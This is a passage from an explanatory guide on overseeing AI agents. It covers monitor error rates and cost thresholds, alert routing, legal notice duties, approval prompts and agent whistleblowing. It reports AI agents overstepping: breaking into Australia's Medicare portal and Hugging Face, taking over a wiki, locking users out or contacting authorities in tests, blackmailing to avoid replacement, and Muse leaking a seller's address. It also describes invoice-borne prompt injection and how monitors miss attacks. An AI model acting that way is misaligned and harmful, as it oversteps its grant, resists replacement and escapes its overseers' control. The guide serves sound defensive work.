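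These results don't predict a monitor's error rates in live use. AgentDrift is synthetic, and the AgentDojo runs come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. One version of GPT-4o accounts for 81.3 per cent of the hijacked sessions. Meta had also evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, which may inflate its results. The team scored each session only after it had ended, too late to prevent harm. The 2 per cent prevalence is an assumption, because nobody knows how many sessions outsiders hijack in practice. The arithmetic is sound at any prevalence, though, and the failures on new tools and a new benchmark are a good reason to distrust a vendor's single accuracy figure.

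### Choose a threshold from costs

A precision of 0.076 looks useless, but whether it is depends on what a review costs and what it can save. Let C be the cost of a false alert, L the loss that a true alert prevents, and p the probability that a session involves misuse. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and staying silent has an expected cost of pL. The firm should therefore alert when

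p > C / (C + L).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives this threshold with the cost of each error measured against the correct decision. Suppose a review costs €50 and stops a fraudulent payment of €2,000. A false alert costs the firm €50. Missing the fraud costs €1,950 more than catching it, because catching it still requires the €50 review. The threshold is therefore 50 / (50 + 1,950), or 2.5 per cent.

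Forgetting to subtract the cost of the review would give a threshold of 2.4 per cent, which hardly matters here. For a €100 payment, the same mistake would give 33 per cent instead of 50. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. He adds that the threshold can vary with the transaction, so it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. At the firm, a €200 payment would need a 25 per cent probability of fraud to justify a review.

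If each hijack in the example would cost €2,000, reviewing the 203 alerts costs about €10,200 and saves about €30,800. Reviewing all 1,000 sessions would cost €50,000 and save €40,000. The detector is therefore worth having, even though 92 per cent of its alerts are false. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, however, the firm would spend €9,600 on reviewing alerts to save €1,500.

The calculation assumes that the firm holds each flagged payment until someone reviews it, and that the reviewer recognises every fraud. If the review comes after the transfer and the firm recovers a quarter of the money on average, a true alert saves only €500. The threshold then rises to 10 per cent, so reviewing alerts with a precision of 7.6 per cent costs more than it saves. Tired reviewers also raise the threshold, because each fraud they approve reduces what the alerts save.

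A total can also hide waste. The sessions with the highest scores may account for most of the savings, while those just above the detector's cut-off cost more to review than they save. To apply the rule to each session, the firm needs a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. A detector that learned from data in which half the sessions were hijacked will give scores that are far too high for a firm where 2 per cent are. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when only the prevalence changes. In terms of odds, the correction is

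new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [b / (1 − b)],

where b is the share of hijacks in the training data and π is the prevalence at the firm. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With b = 0.5 and π = 0.02, the new odds are 9 × 2/98 ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of 15.5 per cent and well above the threshold for a €2,000 payment. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, the same score means a probability of 0.9 per cent, and the firm should let the payment through.

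Elkan's correction assumes that hijacked and innocent sessions each look as they did in training, but new tools and difficult sessions break that assumption. For detectors that rank sessions well but give poor probabilities, Ling and Sheng describe a simpler method, which tries different cut-offs on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. If the share of hijacks in those cases isn't realistic, the firm has to weight the cases to match its own prevalence.

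### A cheap filter and a closer check

Some firms can't afford to run a language-model judge on every session. They can instead run a cheap detector on every session and send only the flagged ones to the judge. Suppose a firm uses the tool-count detector as the filter and AlignmentCheck with Llama as the judge, and both perform at the rates that Abbasi and colleagues measured on AgentDrift.

1. The filter flags 15.4 of the 20 hijacked sessions and 188.2 of the 980 innocent ones.
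2. The judge flags 84.7 per cent of the hijacked sessions it receives, which leaves 13.1 true alerts.
3. It flags 22.1 per cent of the innocent sessions it receives, which leaves 41.6 false alerts.

Precision rises from 0.076 to 0.24, and reviewers get 55 alerts instead of 203. The firm misses seven hijacks instead of five, because the judge can reject true alerts but can't flag sessions the filter let through. At €50 a review and €2,000 a hijack, the net saving rises from about €20,700 to €23,400, before the cost of running the judge.

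These numbers assume that the two checks make independent errors within each class. That means an innocent session that the filter wrongly flags is no more likely than any other innocent session to be wrongly flagged by the judge, and a hijacked session that the filter catches is no easier for the judge to catch than one the filter misses. There is good reason to doubt this, because some sessions, such as those containing a letter about a supplier's new bank account, look suspicious to almost any detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that the language model they used to screen their data had also misclassified the difficult innocent sessions.

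Suppose the judge flags 60 per cent of the innocent sessions that the filter sends it, instead of 22.1 per cent. The firm then gets 113 false alerts with its 13 true ones, a precision of 0.10. The net saving falls to about €19,800, less than with the filter alone, because the judge avoids too few reviews to make up for the extra hijacks it misses. In the worst case the judge flags all 188 of the filter's false alerts, which is possible because on its own it would flag about 217 of the 980 innocent sessions. The firm can measure the judge's error rates on sessions that the filter has already flagged, instead of assuming them.

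Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same trade-off in a deployed classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action without asking the user. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it increased the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

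Both stages receive the same user messages and agent tool calls, so the second stage can correct hasty judgments but can't supply missing evidence. For example, neither stage can determine whether the agent found a job's number in a database or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. At the invented firm, a closer check would do more good by consulting the supplier register than by rereading the same invoice with a larger model.

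Anthropic's rates are also per action, while those of Abbasi and colleagues are per session. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 50 checked actions would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false block, if such blocks were independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, contained a blocked action, but not how many of the blocks were mistaken. A firm comparing two monitors should first convert their error rates to the same unit.

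### Test a monitor before relying on it

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for researchers who evaluate detectors. A team can turn them into a test of its own monitor, whether it built the monitor or bought it:

1. **Collect the firm's own sessions and sort them.** Keep ordinary sessions, difficult innocent ones and failed attacks apart, and separate the successful attacks by pattern. People should check the labels of the difficult sessions, because a language model may misjudge the same ones as the monitor. Put whole tasks in either the training or the test set, since Zavrak found that mixing them inflated the AUROC.
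2. **Fix the threshold before opening the test set.** For a bought monitor, also test the decision rule it comes with, because a monitor that ranks sessions well can still raise mostly false alerts.
3. **Report every group separately.** Give the false-positive rate for each kind of innocent session and the detection rate for each attack pattern.
4. **Calculate precision at several prevalences.** Use 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and 0.1 per cent if the firm expects fewer attacks, and give confidence intervals. The full-text detector raised no false alerts in 825 innocent sessions, yet its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent. Its precision at 2 per cent prevalence could then be 0.77 instead of 1.
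5. **Add unfamiliar tools.** Report what share of the test's tool calls use tools from the training data, and include a test in which many are new.
6. **Look for shortcuts.** Train a simple word-counting detector on the same data. If it scores almost perfectly, the test sessions probably give away the answer through their wording. Then change whatever an attacker controls, such as the length of an email, and see whether the alerts disappear.
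7. **Try data from another source.** If the monitor fails there, train a similar detector on that source to find out whether the task is too difficult or the monitor learned the wrong thing.
8. **Keep some attacks secret from the developers.** Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. After Anthropic had strengthened its classifier against one set of attacks, Apollo tested it on another set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught.
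9. **Run the monitor on live traffic before anyone acts on its alerts.** The team should review the alerts and a random sample of the sessions without one. If the monitor raises too many alerts, raising the threshold brings their number down but doesn't make the monitor better at telling hijacked sessions from innocent ones. When Abbasi and colleagues reset the call-order detector's threshold in this way for unfamiliar fields of work, it caught only 12 to 27 per cent of the hijacks. The random sample also gives a first estimate of prevalence, though a rough one: at one hijack per thousand sessions, a sample of 300 would contain none about three times out of four.

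## Decide who is told

An accurate alert does little good if it reaches the wrong person, so an alert should never go only to the party whose conduct it calls into question. Suppose the accounts assistant's software notifies whoever gave the instruction, since that person knows best what they wanted. This works for the disputed €1,600 invoice, because the employee who asked the assistant to clear the backlog can say at once that she never meant it to pay. With the five invoices from the brother's company, the alert would warn the manager that the monitor had detected what she was doing, and nobody else would hear of it.

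### A route for each suspect

The table applies the rule to each possible suspect. The operator's row uses a different example, a travel site whose booking agent misleads customers, because the invented firm is both principal and operator.

| Suspect | Told first | Told later | Not told yet | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider: the fraudster behind invoice 2207 | the firm's security reviewer, the finance manager, the bank | supplier 311, anyone whose data leaked, the police | the sender of the invoice | The bank may still be able to stop the money, and a reply would warn the fraudster |
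| Principal: the manager who pays her brother's company | an auditor or director who doesn't report to her | the manager, then the police if her explanation fails | the manager and her staff | She could edit the supplier register or produce a false delivery note |
| Operator: the travel site | the provider's misuse team or a regulator | the customers, as soon as somebody confirms the harm | the site's managers | The site has no reason to pass the alert on |
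| Intermediary: the provider that collects card fees | the firm's finance director and an outside auditor | the provider, then a regulator if needed | the provider | It could change the default or the records before the firm has copied them |

The channel matters as well as the recipient. The firm should phone supplier 311 on the number in its register, because the fraudster may control the email thread. It also shouldn't send alerts to the accounts mailbox, because the assistant reads that mailbox and could include details of an investigation in its messages to a supplier.

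The first alert often doesn't show who the suspect is. If a payment goes to an account added to the register last week, a fraudster may have deceived a clerk into adding it, or the manager may have added it herself. The firm should then use the stricter route and not tell anyone who could be responsible until a reviewer has checked who made the change.

The rule can put innocent employees under suspicion from somebody with power over them. In the earlier example, a director who received a copy of every alert would see 188 innocent sessions flagged. A better second recipient is a reviewer who sees only the log entry, closes false alerts and tells nobody about them. Drift needs less caution. The alert about the disputed invoice can go straight to the employee, because she gains nothing by hiding the mistake, with a copy to whoever maintains the assistant's grant.

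### Secrecy towards the suspect

For decades, US banks have had to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit without telling anyone involved in the transaction that they have done so (31 U.S.C. § 5318(g)(2)). They must generally report within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompt the report, or within 60 if they can't identify a suspect.

The rule for national banks, 12 CFR 21.11, also covers suspects inside the bank. Management must promptly tell the board of directors about each report. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank may not tell that person but must tell all the directors who aren't suspects. A bank must report suspected crime by its own staff whatever the amount, while for crime by others the threshold is $5,000 if it has a suspect and $25,000 if it doesn't.

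The secrecy covers only the existence of the report, so the bank may still discuss the underlying facts. It can ask a customer what a transfer was for without mentioning a report. Similarly, the firm can ask all its managers, including the one whose payments raised the alert, for the month's delivery notes. Asking only her would reveal almost as much as showing her the alert.

A bank's report goes to a public authority, and the law protects the bank from civil liability for making it, but an alert at a firm that copies this practice stays with the employer, who may be hostile to the employee for other reasons. The subject of a bank's report may also never learn of it, whereas the firm's employees should get to explain an alert. The firm should therefore decide in advance when the secrecy will end. It can end once the reviewer has copied the log, the register's history and the purchase orders,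 because the manager can then no longer destroy the evidence.

### A trusted contact for people who act alone

Someone who uses an agent for personal banking has no auditor or board to alert. If the user is the victim, alerting them is usually enough, but this may fail if a relative controls their phone or they are confused. US brokers face this problem with older investors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires brokers under Rule 4512 to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact person for each individual customer's account. The broker may contact this person about possible financial exploitation, or to confirm the customer's health or whereabouts. The contact can't trade on the account, and a customer who declines to name one can still open an account.

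FINRA Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. A broker that reasonably believes someone is exploiting such a customer may temporarily hold a payment or trade. Within two business days, the broker must explain the hold to everyone authorized to act on the account and to the trusted contact. The broker leaves out anyone it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation, even if the customer chose that person as the trusted contact.

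Neither rule covers software agents, but a provider could ask each private user to name a contact during set-up. The user would have to agree to what the contact may learn, which for an unusual transfer could be the amount and date but not the conversations that led to it. Telling a relative about every odd purchase would seriously reduce the user's privacy, so alerting the contact makes sense only for large losses or when the user can't be reached.

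### Tell the other side when authority ends

Suppose the firm lets the assistant order printers, then withdraws that permission after a biased purchase. The seller has filled the assistant's orders for months and doesn't know about the change. If another order gets through, perhaps because an old token still works, the firm may have to pay for it.

The reason is *apparent authority*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent can bind a principal if the other side reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. It lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and the surest way to end it is for the principal to notify them.

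The *Restatement*'s commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. This gives the firm little protection, since a seller can argue that an order from the firm's instrument is the firm's order.

So when the firm revokes an agent's permissions in its own systems, it also has to notify every counterparty that has dealt with the agent. The message should give the agent's name, the kind of transaction it may no longer make, the date and time this takes effect, and a person to call about orders in progress. It needn't give the reason. If the firm wrote that it had stopped the agent because a manager was stealing, and this turned out to be false, it would have harmed the manager's reputation with every supplier.

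### Payments before the bank knows

For US consumers, the timing of a notice can determine who bears a loss. *Regulation E* (12 CFR part 1005) limits what customers lose through unauthorized electronic transfers. If a thief uses a lost card and the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing, she usually loses at most $50.

Under the regulation, a transfer isn't "unauthorized" if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access to her account, such as a card or code, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. According to the official commentary, she is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority she gave.

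Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her card details and a $100 limit, and these rules treat the agent like a trusted person.

1. On Monday the agent spends $300. She bears the whole amount, including the $200 above the limit.
2. On Tuesday she switches the agent off in the provider's app, but the bank hears nothing.
3. On Wednesday a delayed order takes another $150. She bears this too.
4. On Thursday she tells the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized.
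5. On Friday another $80 leaves her account. This transfer is unauthorized, and the limits on her liability apply.

It isn't settled whether the rules treat an agent this way. The regulation's text doesn't mention software agents, and it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the person she trusted is the agent's provider, in which case the example still holds. It could also argue that the agent is merely her tool, so that she made every transfer herself and none was unauthorized, even on Friday. If the agent was hijacked, she could reply that the outsider initiated the transfer without authority. The commentary protects customers when somebody obtains their card or code through fraud or robbery, but a fraudster who plants text in a web page obtains neither. Until a regulator or court decides, the safest course is to tell both the bank and the provider.

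Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it would not protect the invented firm even if the firm banked in the United States.

### How notification went in 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to tell many organisations that agents had entered their systems. The agents had overstepped during the AI companies' own training and tests, without anyone exploiting them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case as dangerous action "that no human directed". The cases are therefore evidence about notification, but not about how often people misuse permissions.

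The best documented case began when an unreleased OpenAI model, researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions, got into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare, the national health insurance system run by the agency Services Australia. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly news of the breach reached people. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. Dates are in Australian time.

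| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
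| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The longest avoidable delay, at least 29 days, was between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks it "better to inform even with partial information", and he agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

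A notice based on partial information needs correcting later. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later OpenAI published a fuller account, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the first notice would have had no reason to replace its credentials. Early notice is still better than a month's silence, but the sender should mark which findings are provisional and send corrections to everyone who received the original.

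OpenAI had also failed to get a warning to the right people inside the company. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Later that month, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, it notified Hugging Face and went public within a day.

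OpenAI handled an earlier episode very differently. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity didn't amount to a security incident. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that it had historically treated misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, largely as a research question to report in publications. Who heard about an event therefore depended on how OpenAI classified it. A wiki's owner has pages to clean up however the event is classified, which is a good reason to choose recipients by who was affected.

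OpenAI has since widened its criteria, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) explains that OpenAI sends a notice when a model evades security controls without authorisation or impairs somebody's service. It also sends one when it is unsure whether data were meant to be public. A notice doesn't mean that the model reached private information. The search behind these notices covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs over half a million dollars a day. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* adds that OpenAI generally withholds the recipients' names when this protects them, and lets them decide whether to go public.

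Public reports follow a separate timetable. Under a framework that OpenAI announced on 16 September, any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for publishing simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties, have no fixed deadline. Direct notice needs its own deadline, because outsiders who relied on the public report would wait longest in the cases that affected them most.

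Similarly, India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that several AI providers had disclosed agents reaching live systems at Indian organisations and reading business records, some with personal data. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had detected the access themselves. This is partly because CERT-In learned of the cases from providers, whose disclosures might not include organisations that caught an agent on their own. Hugging Face, for example, publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

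India requires organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, so the deadline never started for organisations that noticed nothing. CERT-In now advises AI developers to promptly notify both the agency and the affected organisation, and advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. The Medicare case shows why log retention matters, because a victim with 30 days of logs could not have checked an 83-day-old claim.

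A recipient also needs enough detail to investigate. *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes that each notice give the system reached, the approximate time, the kinds of data or operations involved, the credential or method used, the steps taken to stop the access and the evidence preserved. At the invented firm, a notice to the supplier about a leak through the query thread could fit all of this, and the reference number both companies recorded at the handover, in half a page.

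### Which legal duties apply

Few of these notices were clearly required. The main reporting laws cover personal data or very severe harm, and ordinary misuse of an agent's permissions often involves neither.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | the organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | applies |
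| GDPR, Article 34 | a breach likely to put people at high risk | the same organisation tells the people affected | without undue delay | applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | a serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | the model's provider tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | without undue delay | applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | a serious incident with a high-risk system | the system's provider tells the national market surveillance authority | usually 15 days at most | little practical effect until the high-risk rules start |
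| California's SB 53 | a "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | the developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | a severe safety incident with a frontier model | the developer tells the state | 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The GDPR comes closest to covering ordinary misuse. If the assistant posts the bank details of 40 sole traders in the query thread, the firm has disclosed personal data without authorization and must assess the risk to those people. It would probably have to tell the authority, and if fraud looked likely, it would have to tell the traders too. If the assistant's provider handles the data on the firm's behalf and discovers the leak first, Article 33 requires the provider to tell the firm without undue delay. The article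 also lets an organisation supply information in phases when it doesn't have everything at once, a rule that came years before OpenAI drew the same lesson about partial information.

The AI Act's incident duties cover more serious events. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that pays suppliers' invoices isn't on the list, so these duties won't cover the accounts assistant even after the rules apply.

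SB 53 has an even narrower trigger. Its critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The manager's €9,000 and the provider's card fees fall far below anything in the table. They may still amount to fraud or breach of contract, but none of these laws requires anyone to report them.

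The firm therefore has to create most reporting duties by contract. It can require the provider to report, within a fixed period, any access outside a grant, and to send the report to a named contact at the firm as well as a general address. Governments may also require reports. Australia is considering compulsory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them.

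### Should the agent report its principal?

All these routes start with a person or a monitor, but the agent itself may be the first to process the evidence. For example, the accounts assistant might read an invoice from the brother's company and an email in which the manager admits that nobody did the work. It could refuse to pay, or it could write to the police.

Some models have reported their users to outsiders in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), its published safety assessment, describes simulations in which the model had access to email, was told to act boldly or take initiative, and found serious wrongdoing by its users. It sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to the media and law enforcement. In one simulation it contacted the US drug regulator about falsified trial data. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire when an agent has incomplete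 or misleading information.

Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined this with a wider set of staged cases in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* They counted an agent as whistleblowing when it disclosed suspected misconduct to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. Rates differed widely between model families. Instructing agents to act morally raised the rates substantially. More complex tasks lowered them, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow that gave the agent other things to do. Whether an agent reported the same evidence could therefore depend on the model and the wording of its instructions, so an agent's decision to report is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The models tested are now old, and staged misconduct is usually clearer than real misconduct.

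The case for reporting is strongest when the principal controls every other way the wrongdoing could come to light. If the travel site cheats its customers, for example, its agent may hold the only record of what happened, and the victims may have no way of finding out if the agent stays silent. We also expect a human accountant who discovers a serious crime to do more than decline the work.

But agents would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose one session in a thousand involves serious misconduct by the principal, and an agent reports every such case but wrongly reports 1 per cent of innocent principals. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would make about eleven reports, ten of them false. Each report would send private documents to an outsider. A person who suspects a colleague can ask around or wait a week, but an agent often sees only one mailbox for a few minutes and may mistake a training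 exercise or a lawyer's hypothetical for fraud. A fraudster could also plant text with invented evidence so that the firm's own agent reports its finance manager.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, it asks Claude to basically rule out doing so without authorization, because the model's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude may object, decline the task, or use a reporting channel opened by someone with the authority to do so.

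Such an internal channel is the most sensible middle course. At the firm, the assistant could have a tool that sends concerns only to the auditor. The assistant would cite log entries and state what it had found, for example that invoice 12 has no delivery note, without accusing anyone of theft. The manager couldn't read the concerns or choose who receives them. The auditor can ask questions that the assistant can't, and can still go to the police.

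*Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) provides some evidence that agents use a channel of this kind. Gomez tested ten models in a scenario where an email agent can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.7 to 1.2 per cent when the agent could escalate to an outside body that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This suggests that a credible, legitimate option can keep agents from drastic action. It doesn't show that agents report their principals accurately, because the scenario concerns an agent's own misconduct.

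An internal channel fails when the wrongdoers run it. For the travel site, reports would have to go outside the company, to the provider's misuse team or a regulator, and the site's contract with the provider would have to specify this in advance. People can then check the evidence before they accuse anyone. They may also have legal protection, such as SB 53's shield for certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

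## Ask for approval, stop the agent and repair the damage

People need time to investigate an alert, and the assistant keeps working in the meantime, so software has to make the first response. People can later reverse that response or go further.

### Six responses, from logging to revoking

The table lists the possible responses from least to most disruptive, with the effect of each on the accounts assistant when it tries to pay invoice 2207 into the fraudster's account.

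| Response | What happens | Effect in the case of invoice 2207 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | the action goes ahead and a reviewer reads the alert later | the fraudster gets the €1,950 |
| Ask | the action waits for a person's answer | the finance manager compares the two account numbers |
| Delay | the action waits for a set time or until somebody has made a check | the payment waits until somebody has phoned supplier 311 |
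| Narrow the grant | the agent works on with fewer permissions | the assistant can pay only accounts in the supplier register |
| Stop | the agent's current run ends | the day's other invoices wait too |
| Revoke | the grant ends, along with every grant derived from it | the assistant can't pay anyone, and the supplier's agent loses its access |

The right choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, because, as Bhatia and Neuman argue, this determines whether a mistake has any remedy. If the assistant writes an unwanted draft email, somebody can delete it, so a log entry is enough. Nobody can take back a disclosed bank account number, so even a moderate suspicion justifies asking for approval first.

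An action can also become harder to undo over time. The firm can cancel a payment that is still waiting in its own system, but once the bank has sent the money, recovery depends on how quickly the fraudster moves it. If the firm sends all its payments at four in the afternoon, it has several hours when a payment is easy to undo.

For invoice 2207, the source trigger raises an alert because the account ending in 4471 isn't in the register. The firm could respond like this:

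1. The monitor holds the payment. This costs little, since suppliers usually allow weeks for payment.
2. It also stops the run that read the invoice. Any hidden text would remain in the assistant's working material and could affect the next invoices. A fresh run without invoice 2207 handles the rest.
3. Somebody phones supplier 311 on the number in the register.
4. If the supplier really has changed banks, a clerk updates the register and releases the payment. If it hasn't, a reviewer examines everything the assistant did after opening the invoice, and the firm limits the grant to registered accounts.
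5. The firm revokes the grant if the planted text may have spread, for instance into the query thread, or if an outsider may have the token.

The firm delays the payment and stops the agent at the same time, because neither causes much disruption here. It doesn't ask the finance manager for approval, because the manager would have to phone to confirm the supplier's new account number.

### Why people approve prompts unread

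Claude Code traditionally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent.

If only one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The share of dangerous commands that people block is more informative. In Anthropic's test, as the software site Hyrax reports it, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier that now makes these decisions by default on many Claude Code plans blocked 937 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early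 in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic tested its own product and used the data to justify the new default, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Programming commands may also be harder to judge than payments. But the decline during a session should concern any operator, because it suggests that harmless prompts make people more likely to approve a dangerous one later.

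Too many prompts can also lead users to avoid them entirely. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users had two ways to do this before the classifier existed. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but must be configured for each new capability, or they could turn off every prompt with a single setting.

Suppose the accounts assistant pays 40 invoices a day and asks the finance manager to approve each one. She gets 200 prompts in a working week. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, she approves harmless payments for about five weeks before a fraudulent one arrives, and by then she has little reason to expect it. If the assistant asks only when an account number differs from the register, she might get two prompts a week.

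She could also approve a list of the day's payments, with the unusual ones at the top. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans and 3 per cent of its individual prompts, from which Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which weakens the comparison. A list would still let the manager compare payments, which is difficult with separate prompts.

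### What a good prompt shows

A poor prompt for invoice 2207 would read, "Allow the assistant to make a bank transfer?" The finance manager would agree, because making transfers is the assistant's job. A better prompt would read: "Pay €1,950 to an account ending in 4471? The register has a different account for supplier 311. The new number comes from an emailed invoice. You may not be able to recover the money."

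A better approval prompt shows the exact payment, the reason for asking and the consequences. The monitor should fill it in from its own records, because a hijacked assistant could describe a new supplier account as a routine update. The prompt should also offer an option besides yes and no, such as holding the payment until somebody has phoned the supplier. If nobody answers, an irreversible action should stay on hold.

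An approval prompt must also go to someone who can judge the request honestly. The manager who pays her brother's company would approve every prompt about its invoices, so a second person has to approve them.

A prompt that offers a standing permission has to explain which later actions will go ahead without another prompt. A seller in Toronto learned this in September 2026.

### The sale of a keyboard

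Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He had listed a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, according to the screenshots that NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes. Muse accepted 10 dollars, as reported by Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, and gave the buyer Robb's home address. (Mint puts the accepted offer at $600, which doesn't fit the listing.)

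The buyer reached the building at about 9.15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9.27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was away and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, explains how this happened. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to handle his Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time", expecting it to still ask him before accepting an offer. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he went through the records with Meta and learned that this permission covered a reply template containing his address.

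Muse's outside actions pass through a separate program called the Sentinel. According to SiliconANGLE, the Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises an action and asks the user only if none does. A standing permission therefore removes the later prompts that Robb was counting on.

David Singleton, an executive at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, first replied that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission in similar cases. Meta then reviewed the case and found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says the company also promised to make the prompt clearer. Muse had written to Robb that it was wrong to treat the pickup location and the automatic replies as permission to send his address, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

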